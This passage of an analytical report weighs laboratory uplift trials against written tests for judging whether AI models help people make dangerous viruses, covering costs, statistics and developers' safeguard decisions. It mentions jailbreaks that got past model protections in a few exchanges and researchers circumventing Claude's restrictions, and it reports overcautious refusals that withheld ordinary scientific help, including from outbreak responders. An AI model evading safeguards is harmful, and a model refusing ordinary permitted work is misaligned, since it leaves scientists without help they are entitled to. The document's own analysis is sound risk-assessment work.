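Because nobody can run a laboratory trial for every new model, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured sign, such as the level of antibodies in the blood, that scientists use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. A correlate of uplift would be a test that is easy to run and whose scores predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory.

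Researchers could use the records of a completed trial to find where a model's advice misled participants or helped them past a difficulty. They would then write test questions that pose the same problems and check whether the models used in the trial fail at the same points. If they do, researchers could give the questions to a new model and estimate how well its users would have done in the trial.

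The cloning results show how such an estimate might work. The success rate in the AI group was the product of three shares: the share of people who requested materials, the share of those who had a workable plan, and the share of those with a workable plan who succeeded in the laboratory.

$$\frac{60}{77} \times \frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} = \frac{12}{77} \approx 16\%$$

A written test can help to estimate only the middle share, which was 48%. Suppose a test suggested that a new model would raise it to 90%. If the other shares stayed the same, 29% of the group would succeed at cloning. But if the people who gained a workable plan were only half as likely to succeed at the bench as the original 29 people who had one, about 22% of the group would succeed. In the control group, 18% succeeded, so the predicted uplift could be substantial or slight depending on how likely the added people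 are to succeed at the bench, which no written test can check.

Even the middle share depends on more than a model's knowledge, because people have to ask the right question, recognise the answer and follow it. A useful test would therefore include the volunteers' own badly worded prompts and incomplete descriptions as well as questions written by experts. A commenter on SecureBio's post who suggested this kind of transcript analysis warned that it would need many assumptions, including about whether a better answer would have changed what the person achieved.

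Some newer tests are closer to the steps that caused trouble. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models had overtaken people on the cloning questions in the original LAB-Bench. LABBench2's new cloning tasks require a complete procedure, including the choice of DNA and reagents. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks from real experiments in which models interpret images of laboratory results and readings from instruments, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that scores on these tests predict what people achieve in the laboratory.

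To show that, researchers would need the same recount for the control group, to tell which mistakes AI caused and which it failed to prevent. They would also need to compare volunteers who got good advice on a step with those who got bad advice on it. The transcripts alone don't allow a fair comparison, because more capable people probably ask better questions and do better in the lab. Randomly assigning volunteers an older or a newer model, as METR did in its pilot, would largely solve this problem.

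The strongest check would be for researchers to test several models, publish the laboratory success rate they expect for each, and then run the trial. One trial can suggest that a test's scores track laboratory success but can't confirm it, because many different tests would fit a single result. METR notes that scores on many tests rise and fall together, so a test built from the volunteers' mistakes should also have to predict the results better than an ordinary biology exam does.

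Researchers would have to repeat the check from time to time because, as SecureBio warns, the gap between a score and the underlying ability can widen once scores affect decisions. A correlate found in novices doing cloning might also not hold for trained biologists, who are likely to make different mistakes.

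## What the trials cost and how late they arrive

Researchers would need several trials to check whether a written test predicts what people achieve in the laboratory, but they have completed only one large trial. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per volunteer. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and concludes that money is less of an obstacle than people might assume. SecureBio sees a much bigger gap, estimating that a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a trial with enough statistical power costs millions.

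### Why the estimates differ

The prices hardly conflict. The virology test's cost falls within SecureBio's range, and the Active Site trial cost roughly what SecureBio would expect. Only LAB-Bench's cost is far outside that range. The disagreement is mostly about how long each kind of evidence stays useful.

Running an existing test on a new model costs a fraction of what the test cost to develop. If developers used a $0.4 million test on 20 models, its development would have cost $20,000 per model. A trial, however, needs new volunteers each time. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that adding another model for the same volunteers to use is straightforward. But the trial would then only measure what people achieve with a wider choice of models. To measure the effect of each model, researchers would need a separate group of volunteers for each.

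Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR argues that a test valued mainly for confirming that models don't beat experts loses much of that value once they do, often within months. A $0.4 million test costs $0.8 million a year if it lasts six months and $0.2 million a year if it lasts two years. SecureBio expects tests to last a few model generations, because it also values them for comparing models.

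The virology test shows how far apart these two lifespans can be. Leading models already outscored the average expert when SecureBio published it in April 2025, so it could help rule out risk only for weaker models. Yet 17 months later it could still distinguish between the best models. It was therefore good value for tracking progress, but not for showing that a developer's newest model was safe.

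Both organisations have a stake in the comparison. METR's post is by a senior author of the trial, and SecureBio builds tests.

The trial had a modest effect on forecasters' opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute showed the results to 65 of the forecasters it had surveyed earlier. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

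### From design to publication

The trial took more than a year of dedicated work by a team of four. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get approvals and recruit volunteers before the eight weeks of sessions could start.

| Date | The trial | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Before late June 2025 | Design, pilots, approvals and recruitment | |
| 26 June 2025 | Sessions begin, with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 among the models | |
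| August 2025 | Sessions end on 22 August | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| November to December 2025 | Analysis | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | Results published on 18 February | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex |

The results came out almost eight months after the first session and six months after the last. The closer analysis of the cloning records came more than a year after the sessions ended.

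After this delay, a trial's results can be nearly current for one skill and out of date for another. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best score on the virology test rose by only four percentage points. But in RAND's study of DNA design, GPT-5 and two later models reliably avoided a mistake that earlier ones kept making.

Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to METR. An eight-week trial wouldn't fit into that time, even without counting preparation and analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that repeating a full trial too often could halt developers' testing and leave policymakers responding to outdated threats.

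### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI doubles novices' success at the three core tasks, from the control group's 6.6% to 13.2%. They want 80% power, and they use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect harm as well as benefit. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

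The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the bottom line is the square of the difference that the researchers want to detect. For this example:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.0616 + 0.1146)}{0.066^2} \approx 317$$

The trial would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. It would cost about $7.9 million if all costs rose in proportion to the number of volunteers, but the real figure would be lower because many costs are fixed. A laboratory the size of Active Site's would need more than four eight-week rounds, and new models would come out between rounds.

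Other outcomes would require fewer people:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| Virus production, doubled | 12% | 24% | 160 |
| A hypothetical easier step, doubled | 30% | 60% | 40 |
| Cell culture, at the rates observed | 55.3% | 68.8% | 200 |
| All three core tasks, fivefold | 6.6% | 33% | 32 |

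Doubling a common outcome is easier to detect than doubling a rare one because the difference in percentage points is larger. But an easy task leaves less room for improvement. Success at cell culture can't double from 55%, and detecting the smaller gain that volunteers appeared to make would take about 200 people in each group.

Easier outcomes are also less informative about the hazard. Active Site acknowledges that success at individual tasks is a less direct proxy for completing the whole workflow. In Active Site's trial, more people with AI than without it reached every step of cloning except the last. A trial that stopped one step earlier would therefore have favoured AI, even though slightly fewer people with AI completed the task.

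Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a procedure into segments and letting volunteers attempt each one even if they failed the one before, so that every volunteer provides data on every segment. The drawback is that researchers must supply good materials at the start of each segment, whereas someone working alone would have to use whatever they had made.

A government concerned only about a fivefold increase could also save money by running a smaller trial. It could detect an increase that large with about 32 people in each group (last row of the table), or about 53 at the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Trials meant to rule out a doubling cost more, so before paying for a trial, governments and developers should decide how small an uplift would change their plans.

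### Approvals, staff and experts

Active Site needed an ethics board's approval for its protocol and every amendment, and separate approval from a biosafety committee. Amendments can be urgent, as when Hong and colleagues had to relax the pipetting standard for moving on to the next tasks on the second day because so few volunteers were meeting it. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that the materials must remain harmless after any likely mistake, which limits the tasks researchers can choose.

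METR considers the shortage of skilled staff the main barrier, and more money wouldn't quickly solve it. METR particularly wants people who are good at running operations. Future teams will also have to work out how to teach novices to use new models and how to find the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of transcripts.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The 16 studies they discussed covered several fields and had a median of 110 participants, far fewer than the 640 in the example above. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit the attackers they are interested in, so they have to use students or professionals with different motives.

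Trials with trained biologists would also be hard to staff, because few working biologists could leave their jobs for eight weeks of half-day sessions, as in the Active Site trial. Paying them would be affordable. SecureBio paid biologists $200 for up to five hours' work on its agent tasks. At $40 an hour, the Active Site trial's 156 hours would cost $6,240 per person, or about $620,000 for 100 people.

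### Keeping AI out of the control group

It is usually harder to keep a control group away from AI than from a trial drug, because almost anyone can open a chatbot. Active Site blocked even the AI summaries in search results and kept the two groups in separate rooms, but a few people in the control group still used AI.

Uplift looks smaller when people in the control group secretly use AI. If one in five of them did so in the example above and got the full benefit, the control group's success rate would rise from 6.6% to 7.9%, and the researchers would need about 530 people in each group instead of 320.

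Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, rewarding participants for following the rules, and holding an "amnesty" after the study in which they could admit to using AI without penalty. Researchers can then exclude the data of those who admit it, but this may make the groups less comparable, because struggling participants may have been more likely to cheat. As companies build AI into more everyday software, a control group without it will also look less like ordinary life.

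Models can also change during a study. One interviewee noticed a model refusing more requests after an update and no longer had access to the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version, which would make the result easier to interpret. But volunteers would then miss any improvements released during the trial. Active Site chose to include those improvements.

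### Regular trials

METR proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, while developers continue to run written tests on every model in between. The trials would help validate the tests. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one large trial a year.

Running trials more often helps less than it seems if each takes as long to report as Active Site's did. With a new trial every six months, the latest published result would come from sessions that began 8 to 14 months earlier, or 11 months on average. With one trial a year, published a month after its sessions ended, the average would be about nine months. Faster analysis could therefore help more than a second trial each year, and would probably need fewer staff.

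METR also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, in which researchers would recruit new people as models come out. With a permanent laboratory, they wouldn't have to start from scratch each time. But few people would test each model, so the trial could quickly detect only very large effects. Researchers could save money by comparing new volunteers with earlier control groups, but people's familiarity with AI and the resources on the internet would have changed since then.

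Vaccaro and colleagues want to use test scores to predict uplift between trials, an idea similar to SecureBio's correlates of uplift. They propose a regression, a formula that weights each test by how well its scores track uplift. There has been only one large laboratory trial, so researchers don't yet have enough data to estimate those weights.

Pooled funding would make regular trials easier to sustain. METR suggests that AI companies contribute or that government AI safety institutes run the trials, and Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a consortium. Large funders can already afford $1.9 million, so the main benefit of pooling would be steady work for an experienced team. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose small, fast grants for when a model's abilities jump unexpectedly. In biology, these grants would work only if a laboratory already had its staff and approvals.

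Companies that pay for trials have a stake in the results. Registering the analysis plan in advance reduces the risk of bias, and Vaccaro and colleagues want government institutes to host a secure register for studies too sensitive to describe publicly.

### A standard for reporting results

Faster trials help outsiders only if researchers publish enough detail. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected three of the 16 studies to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee said that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a complex project.

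In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for written and automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat model a test addresses, which results would rule a capability in or out, which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were on. Developers should also give an example question, the uncertainty in the scores and details of any human comparison group. If some of this is too sensitive to publish, they can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

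The standard also calls for developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release. This would show whether anyone had time to act on the evidence, though it wouldn't make trials faster. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves. A developer could follow it fully and still run a weak test, although readers would find the weakness easier to spot.

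### Releases that can't be reversed

In proposing regular trials, METR assumes that developers can partly reverse their release decisions. In its view, a company that can still tighten a model's safeguards may be able to accept a few months of higher risk if misuse is unlikely. But the company can't take back advice the model has already given.

A developer that has released a model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, no longer has that option by the time the trial's results arrive. METR notes that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so an open model's hazard could keep growing after release. Its developer therefore needs the evidence before release, from a trial of a version without safeguards. Even a reassuring result would apply only to the tools and skills people had at the time of the trial.

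Trials of closed models could give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four to eight months. If the gap is similar in biology, trial results that take eight months to appear would probably come out after open models had caught up. Results published within three months would give developers of open models one to five months to decide whether to release the weights.

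## The case for acting on test scores early

Results from laboratory trials arrive too late to guide the release of the models tested, so METR recommends that developers start work on safeguards before any trial has found uplift. Developers could use high scores on written tests, which are available before release, as the signal to start.

The first premise is that test scores should rise before uplift does, because a model has to know how to rescue a failed experiment before it can talk a novice through the rescue. Safeguards also take time to develop. METR thinks recent classifiers probably took teams of software engineers months. A developer that starts only after a trial has found a danger must either delay release or leave the model without adequate safeguards in the meantime. Finally, an epidemic would do far more harm than some unnecessary engineering. If all this is right, a test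 can be useful even if it overstates the hazard, because it gives developers time to prepare.

The evidence for this order of events is incomplete because no large laboratory trial has yet found clear uplift after the high scores of early 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues think trials with newer models could find it, which would make the 2025 scores an early warning. If repeated trials keep finding little uplift, the scores were a false alarm.

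A virology test also covers only one way AI could help. GovAI identifies three barriers that AI might lower for a lone attacker: finding a virus that could cause an epidemic, making it in a laboratory, and planning an attack without being caught. A virology test could give early warning that AI is lowering the second barrier but miss progress on the other two.

### How much a result should change a belief

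An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer can learn from a test or a trial. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning it would give novices substantial uplift in the laboratory. The developer has a written test with an alarm level. A dangerous model scores above that level 95% of the time, and a harmless one still does so 50% of the time, because a model can know the answers without being much use to a novice.

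Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous once it has passed:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.50} \approx 17\%$$

The developer could also run a trial with a 36% chance of detecting the uplift from a dangerous model and a 5% chance of a false positive for a harmless one. The table applies the test and the trial separately to 1,000 imaginary models, 100 of them dangerous.

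| Result | Dangerous models with this result | Harmless models with this result | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| Fails the test | 5 | 450 | 1% |
| Trial detects uplift | 36 | 45 | 44% |
| Trial detects nothing | 64 | 855 | 7% |

Failing the test is strong evidence that a model is safe, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. The trial is more informative when its result is positive. A positive result raises the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to above 40%, while a null result lowers it only to 7%, because the trial would miss most dangerous models.

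The 36% is the power Hong and colleagues calculate for their trial if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. If "dangerous" instead meant a fivefold increase in success, power would be at least 95%, and a null result would cut the developer's belief to less than 1%. So how reassuring the trial is depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. Hong and colleagues also caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

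In mid-2025, developers had models with high test scores, and a few months later they had a trial that detected no significant effect. If the two results are independent for a model of a given kind, together they raise the belief in the example from 10% to about 12%. Someone who started at 10% and cared about a doubling should therefore not have been reassured by the end of the year.

### Weighing the cost of safeguards

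How strongly a developer must believe in the danger before it acts depends on two amounts. $C$ is the full cost of the safeguards, including research they block, and $L$ is the loss they would avert if the model were dangerous. With a belief of $p$, acting is worthwhile if the expected loss averted is greater than the cost:

$$p \times L > C \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If safeguards would avert a loss ten times their cost, the developer should act once its belief exceeds 10%. It would then act on a pass but not on a null trial alone. If the safeguards would avert a loss fifty times their cost, it should act at 2%, and its belief would still be above that level after a null trial.

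The next table compares four policies for the 1,000 imaginary models. Safeguards for one model cost 1 unit, and each policy's total is the cost of its safeguards plus the losses from dangerous models without them.

| Policy | Models given safeguards | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if L = 5 | Total cost if L = 10 | Total cost if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
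| Act if the trial detects uplift | 81 | 64 | 401 | 721 | 6,481 |
| Act if the model passes the test | 545 | 5 | 570 | 595 | 1,045 |
| Safeguards for every model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Acting on the test is therefore justified only if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. With these numbers, acting on the test is better than acting on the trial once the averted loss is about eight times the cost of safeguards. If the loss is more than about 90 times the cost, the developer should apply safeguards to every model and doesn't need the test. The table was also calculated as if trial results arrived as quickly as test results, which favours the trial.

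Luca Righetti, who was also a senior author on the Active Site trial, has tried to estimate the real loss for GovAI. He estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is equivalent to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion.

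If safeguards averted half of this loss and cost society $5 billion a year, the developer should act once its belief reaches 10%. If they cost $1 billion, it should act at 2%. These costs are invented, and the $100 billion is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the median estimates of the 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed his work imply about half as many extra deaths as his. His estimate also assumes a much larger uplift than anyone has found in a laboratory, so a developer can't apply it directly to a model that has only passed a written test.

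Safeguards also prevent less of the loss if people can get around them. Cisco researchers needed only five exchanges to get past the protections on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

Developers make a similar but simpler calculation when they set capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes these thresholds as conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, and suggests using explicit limits on risk to help set them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends conservative thresholds, so that a model is still not dangerous if it performs somewhat better in real use than in testing.

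### What forecasters expected

Nobody can observe how much the risk of an epidemic changes with an AI's test score, so researchers have asked forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their estimates for hypothetical advances in AI.

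The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. For an epidemic of exactly 100,000 deaths, that increase means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Most participants thought AI would not match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025.

These answers appear to support early action, but they don't show that passing the test makes an epidemic five times as likely. A model that matched virologists years ahead of schedule would also suggest that AI in general was advancing faster than expected, and the forecasters may have been responding to that. They gave a slightly lower risk, 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, even though making a virus is far closer to an attack than passing a written test.

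A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute raises further doubt. The institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028. It did so after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. It rose to only 0.7% if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, and to 1.3% if half the volunteers succeeded at the core tasks. The two surveys used different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the comparison is rough. But the second panel apparently didn't think the high test score had already raised the risk fivefold.

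The second panel also forecast the result of the Active Site trial.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, which is well outside the trial's 95% interval. They also expected it to slightly more than double the success rate, which the trial can't rule out. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results in both arms of the trial. They overestimated what novices could do even without AI, which is surprising if people with bench experience best understand how hard the work is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the institute cautions that the differences between groups of forecasters are uncertain.

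Across the two surveys, models achieved high test scores earlier than forecasters expected but provided less uplift. The gap between scores and uplift was therefore longer than forecasters had assumed. If uplift eventually follows, the longer gap gives developers more time to build safeguards.

### When every model passes

Passing a test is evidence of danger only if dangerous models pass more often than harmless ones. Suppose models improve until 90% of harmless ones pass the test in the example. A pass then raises the developer's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%. If every model passes, a pass doesn't change the estimate at all. Biology tests have largely reached this point, since leading models now routinely outscore experts.

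A developer could raise the alarm level. If 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones passed at the new level, a pass would raise the developer's estimate of the chance of danger to 31%. But the test would miss 20 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 5, and it would give less warning because models would reach the higher level later.

Nobody knows the real pass rates for dangerous and harmless models, because measuring them would require models already known to be one or the other. One large trial of several models used together can't supply those. Developers therefore choose alarm levels by judgement. Most have used expert performance because it is easy to explain, although a model that beats experts doesn't necessarily help novices.

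Repeated passes also add little information. If a model passes a test and then proves harmless, the next model's pass should cause less concern unless its score is much higher or the test covers something new. The warning of early 2025 was most useful when it first came, and developers now need other evidence to tell how the danger is changing.

### The cost of false alarms

In the first example, 450 of the 545 models that passed were harmless, so 83% of the alarms were false. If every alarm led a developer to restrict biology questions, many scientists would lose useful help for no benefit.

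In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a laboratory method used on patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer for biosecurity reasons, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and the open-weight models all answered. A molecular biologist scored the best two open-weight answers at 85% and the Opus 5 answer at 75%. This was one question with one judge, but it illustrates how a refusal can withhold ordinary scientific help while offering little protection, because the same help is available elsewhere.

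False alarms can also weaken defences against disease. Origo reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. If safeguards slow the response to natural outbreaks, some people will die as a result, and justifying the safeguards requires more confidence that the model is dangerous.

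Warnings that prove wrong may also make people less willing to believe later ones. In 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers got around Claude's restrictions and used it for potentially harmful work on pathogens or toxins, though it did not claim that they meant harm. The virologist Kristian Andersen told Science that many or all of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews's *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an opinion piece by an anonymous biologist on cremieux.xyz, argues that the company makes strong public claims about biological risk on weak public evidence, and that this could provoke regulation that holds back new treatments. The piece does not measure lost trust. Still, a developer that warns early should say that a high score is a reason to prepare, not proof that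 its model can help someone make a weapon.

### Whether trained people gain first

Early warning also depends on which users developers study. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so a model's new ability may help them long before it helps novices. By the time a trial finds uplift among novices, experts may have had similar or greater help for months or years.

GovAI argues the opposite. It judges AI by how much risk it adds, and some experts could probably make a dangerous virus already. Righetti cites an assessment by Rose and colleagues (2024) that gave novices at most a 5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55% to 75%. AI therefore has more room to change what novices can do, and there are far more novices than experts.

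The table uses Righetti's estimates to compare the groups. For each group, it multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus and by the share of those who would try in a given year. It doesn't account for attackers who would be caught or whose virus would fail to spread.

| Group | People | Could make a virus, without and with AI | Attempts per 1,000 years without AI | Attempts per 1,000 years with AI |
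|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% and 40% | 9 | 18 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% and 11% | 6 | 132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% and 1% | 2 | 40 |

People with PhDs account for about half of the attempts without AI and less than a tenth with it. Part of the increase in the other two groups comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of capable people who try. These figures come from multiplying rounded central estimates, so they are cruder than his own simulations, in which the risk of an epidemic rises about sevenfold.

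The two positions are more compatible than they look. If AI helped the PhDs first, attempts would rise by about half, from 17 to 26 per 1,000 years, and a trial on novices would show no effect. The much larger increase would come later, when AI helped everyone else. On these figures, AI's effect on trained people is the better early signal, even though novices are the larger eventual danger. But the figures cover only lone attackers, and expert teams designing new pathogens could change this comparison.

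The on-screen trials don't show whether novices or experts gain first, because OpenAI gave its experts a less restricted model than its students, and Zhang and colleagues gave AI only to novices. Anthropic's five cases show that trained people already use models for sensitive work, but not how much the models helped. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

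The distinction may also matter less as models become better at programming. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers used to expect chatbots to help novices and specialised biological models to help experts. Agents that write programs could let more people use those specialised models and help them remove the models' safeguards. An agent task could detect this ability, which a written virology test would miss.

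### Building safeguards and switching them on

Most objections to acting early concern safeguards in use, and a classifier that a developer has built but not switched on doesn't refuse anyone's question. METR treats when to start developing safeguards and when they must work reliably as separate decisions, and the two require different evidence.

Suppose that a dangerous model without safeguards would cause an expected loss of 100 units a year, and that safeguards take six months to build at a cost of 5 units. If the model is dangerous and the developer waits for proof before building them, the expected loss during those six months is 50 units. After the model passes the written test, the developer believes there is a 17% chance that it is dangerous, so starting at once saves an expected 8.5 units for a cost of 5. This assumes that later evidence would reveal the danger, but a trial with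 36% power would often miss it.

Now suppose that switching on the safeguards would prevent the whole loss but block research worth 20 units a year. The developer should switch them on only if its belief exceeds 20%, so a pass is not quite enough. A pass followed by a trial that detected uplift would raise the belief to about 60%, which is easily enough. But if the blocked research were worth only 10 units, the pass alone would be enough. Separating the two decisions therefore doesn't always give a developer a reason to wait.

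Written tests are well suited to deciding when to start building safeguards because they are cheap, quick and unlikely to miss a dangerous model if testers get its best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting an alarm to go off some months before a model reaches the real capability threshold, a margin called a safety buffer. If safeguards take six months to build, and top scores on the Virology Capabilities Test keep rising at their recent pace, a developer would need to set its alarm about five points below the score it considered dangerous, but that score is hard to determine.

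To decide whether to switch safeguards on, developers need evidence of what people can do with the model. An on-screen trial can show whether the model improves people's plans, and a laboratory trial can show whether novices using it succeed at the practical work. If the concern is misuse by trained biologists, the trial has to include them. Cyber attacks are an exception to the need for human trials, because if an agent completes an attack by itself, a person running it could do the same.

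Developers may still have a reason to use safeguards before that evidence is available. METR points out that early use lets developers find the safeguards' weaknesses and block fewer harmless questions. A developer could get some of this benefit by running a classifier without letting it block anything and counting how many ordinary scientists it would have stopped.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't switch safeguards on. A high test score should therefore weigh more heavily in the decision to publish than it would for a model the developer keeps on its own servers.

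## What developers and governments have acted on

Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger biological safeguards without waiting for the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Anthropic did so about a month before the first session, and OpenAI three weeks into the sessions. The table lists these and the other main decisions, two of which concern cyberattacks.

| Date | Developer and model | Decision | Main evidence | Grounds |
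|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | Written tests, on-screen planning trial, experts' probing | Couldn't rule the danger out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology | Written tests, experts' ratings, a few agent tasks | Precaution without definitive evidence |
| 2025 | Google | More precautionary measures | Test results | Couldn't rule the danger out |
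| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 probably reached, CB-2 not reached | On-screen trials, experts' judgement | A judgement that the model could help |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Tighter security before release | Early cyber testing | Couldn't rule the danger out |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cyber | Agent tasks, experts' testing | A finding that the model had crossed the threshold |

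### Safeguards without proof

ASL-3 is a set of protections against misuse and theft of a model. Anthropic's policy at the time required these protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 but said it had not determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

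According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the evaluations included the planning trial, probing by experts, written virology questions and a task on evading DNA screening. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many people thought.

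The eight-person pilot can't establish much either way, but it shows why a null result doesn't automatically reassure a developer. If novices succeed without AI, AI has added nothing, but the skill barrier that was supposed to stop them also looks weaker.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing the safeguards while its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them. Anthropic also kept their scope narrow, which limited the downside of acting on a false alarm. The classifiers were meant to stop extended help with weapons work, not to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

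In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It based the decision on a small improvement over earlier models that were already close to the threshold, arguing that several such improvements could add up to crossing it.

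The individual results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. It scored highest on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but no model reached the median expert's 42%. On ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. That comparison is biased in ChatGPT agent's favor because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

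OpenAI also had seven experts use a version without safeguards for three to five hours each. They expected it to help especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. They also found errors in its advice that could make a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. Active Site's volunteers had the same problem that summer.

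Counting small improvements together keeps a developer from approving each model just because it is only slightly better than the last. But no single result triggered the decision, so outsiders can't tell which result would reverse it. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged the lack of definitive evidence. A colleague said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording when it classified GPT-5 as High soon afterwards.

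Google's added precautions are less well documented. The Hindustan Times reports that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, increased its precautions in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The newspaper adds that results such as those on the Virology Capabilities Test influenced the developers' decisions.

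### Anthropic's later findings

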